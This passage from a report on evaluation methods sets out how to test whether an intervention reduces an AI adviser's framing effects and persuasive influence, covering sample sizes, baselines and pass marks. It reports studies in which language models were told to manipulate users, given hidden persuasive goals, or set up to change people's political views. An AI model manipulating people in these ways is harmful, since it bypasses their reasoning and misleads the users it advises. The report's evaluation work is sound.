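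The net shift is easier to measure because it averages the two framings. With 196 people in each group, the two framings together have 392. Comparing them with 392 unadvised people would give an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 10 points. The whole test then needs 1,176 people. Six of Teng's 53 participants missed the follow-up, and an evaluator who expected to lose the same share would need to recruit about 1,330.

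If a test of this size produced the invented percentages, the 95% interval for the reduction in the frame gap would run from about 12 to 40 points, and the interval for the net shift from about 3 to 17. The remaining gap, measured at 4 points, could be anywhere from zero to 14. So the evaluator could conclude that the intervention moved people towards A and reduced the effect of framing, but not that it eliminated that effect.

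Druckman's groups were much smaller. If we assume 57 students in each, the interval for the reduction in the framing effect runs from about 5 to 53 points when the programme with the certain outcome was labelled with the student's own party. The interval for the shift in the average is narrower, at about 9 to 32 points.

### Results that are easy to misread

To save money, an evaluator might use people who saw both framings as the baseline instead of an unadvised group. Druckman proposed this baseline for measuring framing effects, but in several medical experiments the answers of people who saw both framings were closer to one framing than the other. Suppose the intervention in the invented example was showing both framings. The baseline would then be 60% instead of 50%, so the net shift with the intervention would be zero by definition. The advice alone would seem to push people 10 points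 away from A, and the intervention would appear to correct a bias that it had in fact created.

Another mistake is to count every change of opinion as harm. By that measure, the warning about ChatGPT's political bias that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested would look like a success, although it made a truthful chatbot worse at correcting people's mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which bypasses or undermines people's reasoning, from rational persuasion, which gives them facts and reasons they can examine. One way to separate the two is to give an extra group only the facts from the advice, stated plainly. If 60% of that group also choose A, the facts probably explain the shift.

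The effect of advice has to be measured directly, because the number of manipulative phrases in it may not predict that effect. When Akbulut and colleagues explicitly told a model to manipulate people about public policy, 30.3% of its responses contained a tactic such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how they affected people's beliefs or behaviour on policy.

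Users' ratings of an adviser can overstate or understate its influence on them. Maier's participants rated ChatGPT about 0.9 standard deviations more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but donated about the same amount after talking to either. They also thought advisers were less manipulative when the advisers agreed with them. Teng's participants rated a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing, though only the persuasive one changed their moral judgements.

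Influence can also fall without a clear change in trust. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of 3,208 Americans that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to a model set up to change their political views. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%) but didn't significantly affect their trust in generative AI. This is a much larger reduction than earlier studies of general warnings would suggest, perhaps because this warning described one-sided persuasion and people encountered such persuasion moments later.

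Orchinik and Rand also point out a problem with comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation. Some people give an extreme answer partly by chance and would give a milder one next time anyway. Because the model usually argued against the person's initial view, that shift looks like persuasion. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups is still reliable, because chance affects both alike. An evaluator can therefore ask for opinions beforehand to make the estimates more precise, as long as they ask every group and draw their conclusions from comparing the groups.

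Testing only one topic is risky too. Orchinik and Rand used 15 political topics in their second experiment and found that the model changed people's views much more on some than on others, though the percentage by which the warning reduced this effect did not vary significantly. Akbulut's results differed between policy, finance and health, and between India and the other two countries. An evaluator could list actual user questions, draw 20 at random and spread the participants across them. Each question would have too few participants to analyze separately, but the evaluator would learn more about the adviser from the average than from a precise result on one famous dilemma.

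### What counts as failure

The evaluator should set the pass mark before collecting data. For equivalency framing, a pass might require the frame gap to fall by at least 10 points and the net shift towards the adviser's recommendation to rise by no more than 5 points. For emphasis framing, the frame gap matters less, so the pass mark should depend more on the net shift and on how well people recall the other side.

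If the adviser recommends A, the hypothetical intervention fails, and high fairness ratings shouldn't change that verdict. It closes the frame gap but moves people towards the recommendation. Unless they also become more accurate or better informed, the developer has only made the adviser more persuasive. The influence is also harder to notice, because people who read opposite framings now give similar answers.

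On a factual question, a shift of any size towards the right answer is a success. If the adviser is right as often as it is in normal use and the intervention lowers overall accuracy, the intervention fails, even if it stops some people from following bad advice. On a question of value, the evaluator can't prove that 60% choosing A is worse than 50%. But a developer who promised to reduce the adviser's influence should have to explain the extra 10 percentage points, for example by pointing to a relevant fact that people learned.

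An intervention can also pass on the day and fail later, if the frame gap has reopened by the time people have to decide.

An inconclusive result should not count as passing the test. If a test with 1,176 people found a net shift of 3 points, the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 10, so the intervention could still be moving people as far towards A as the one that failed.
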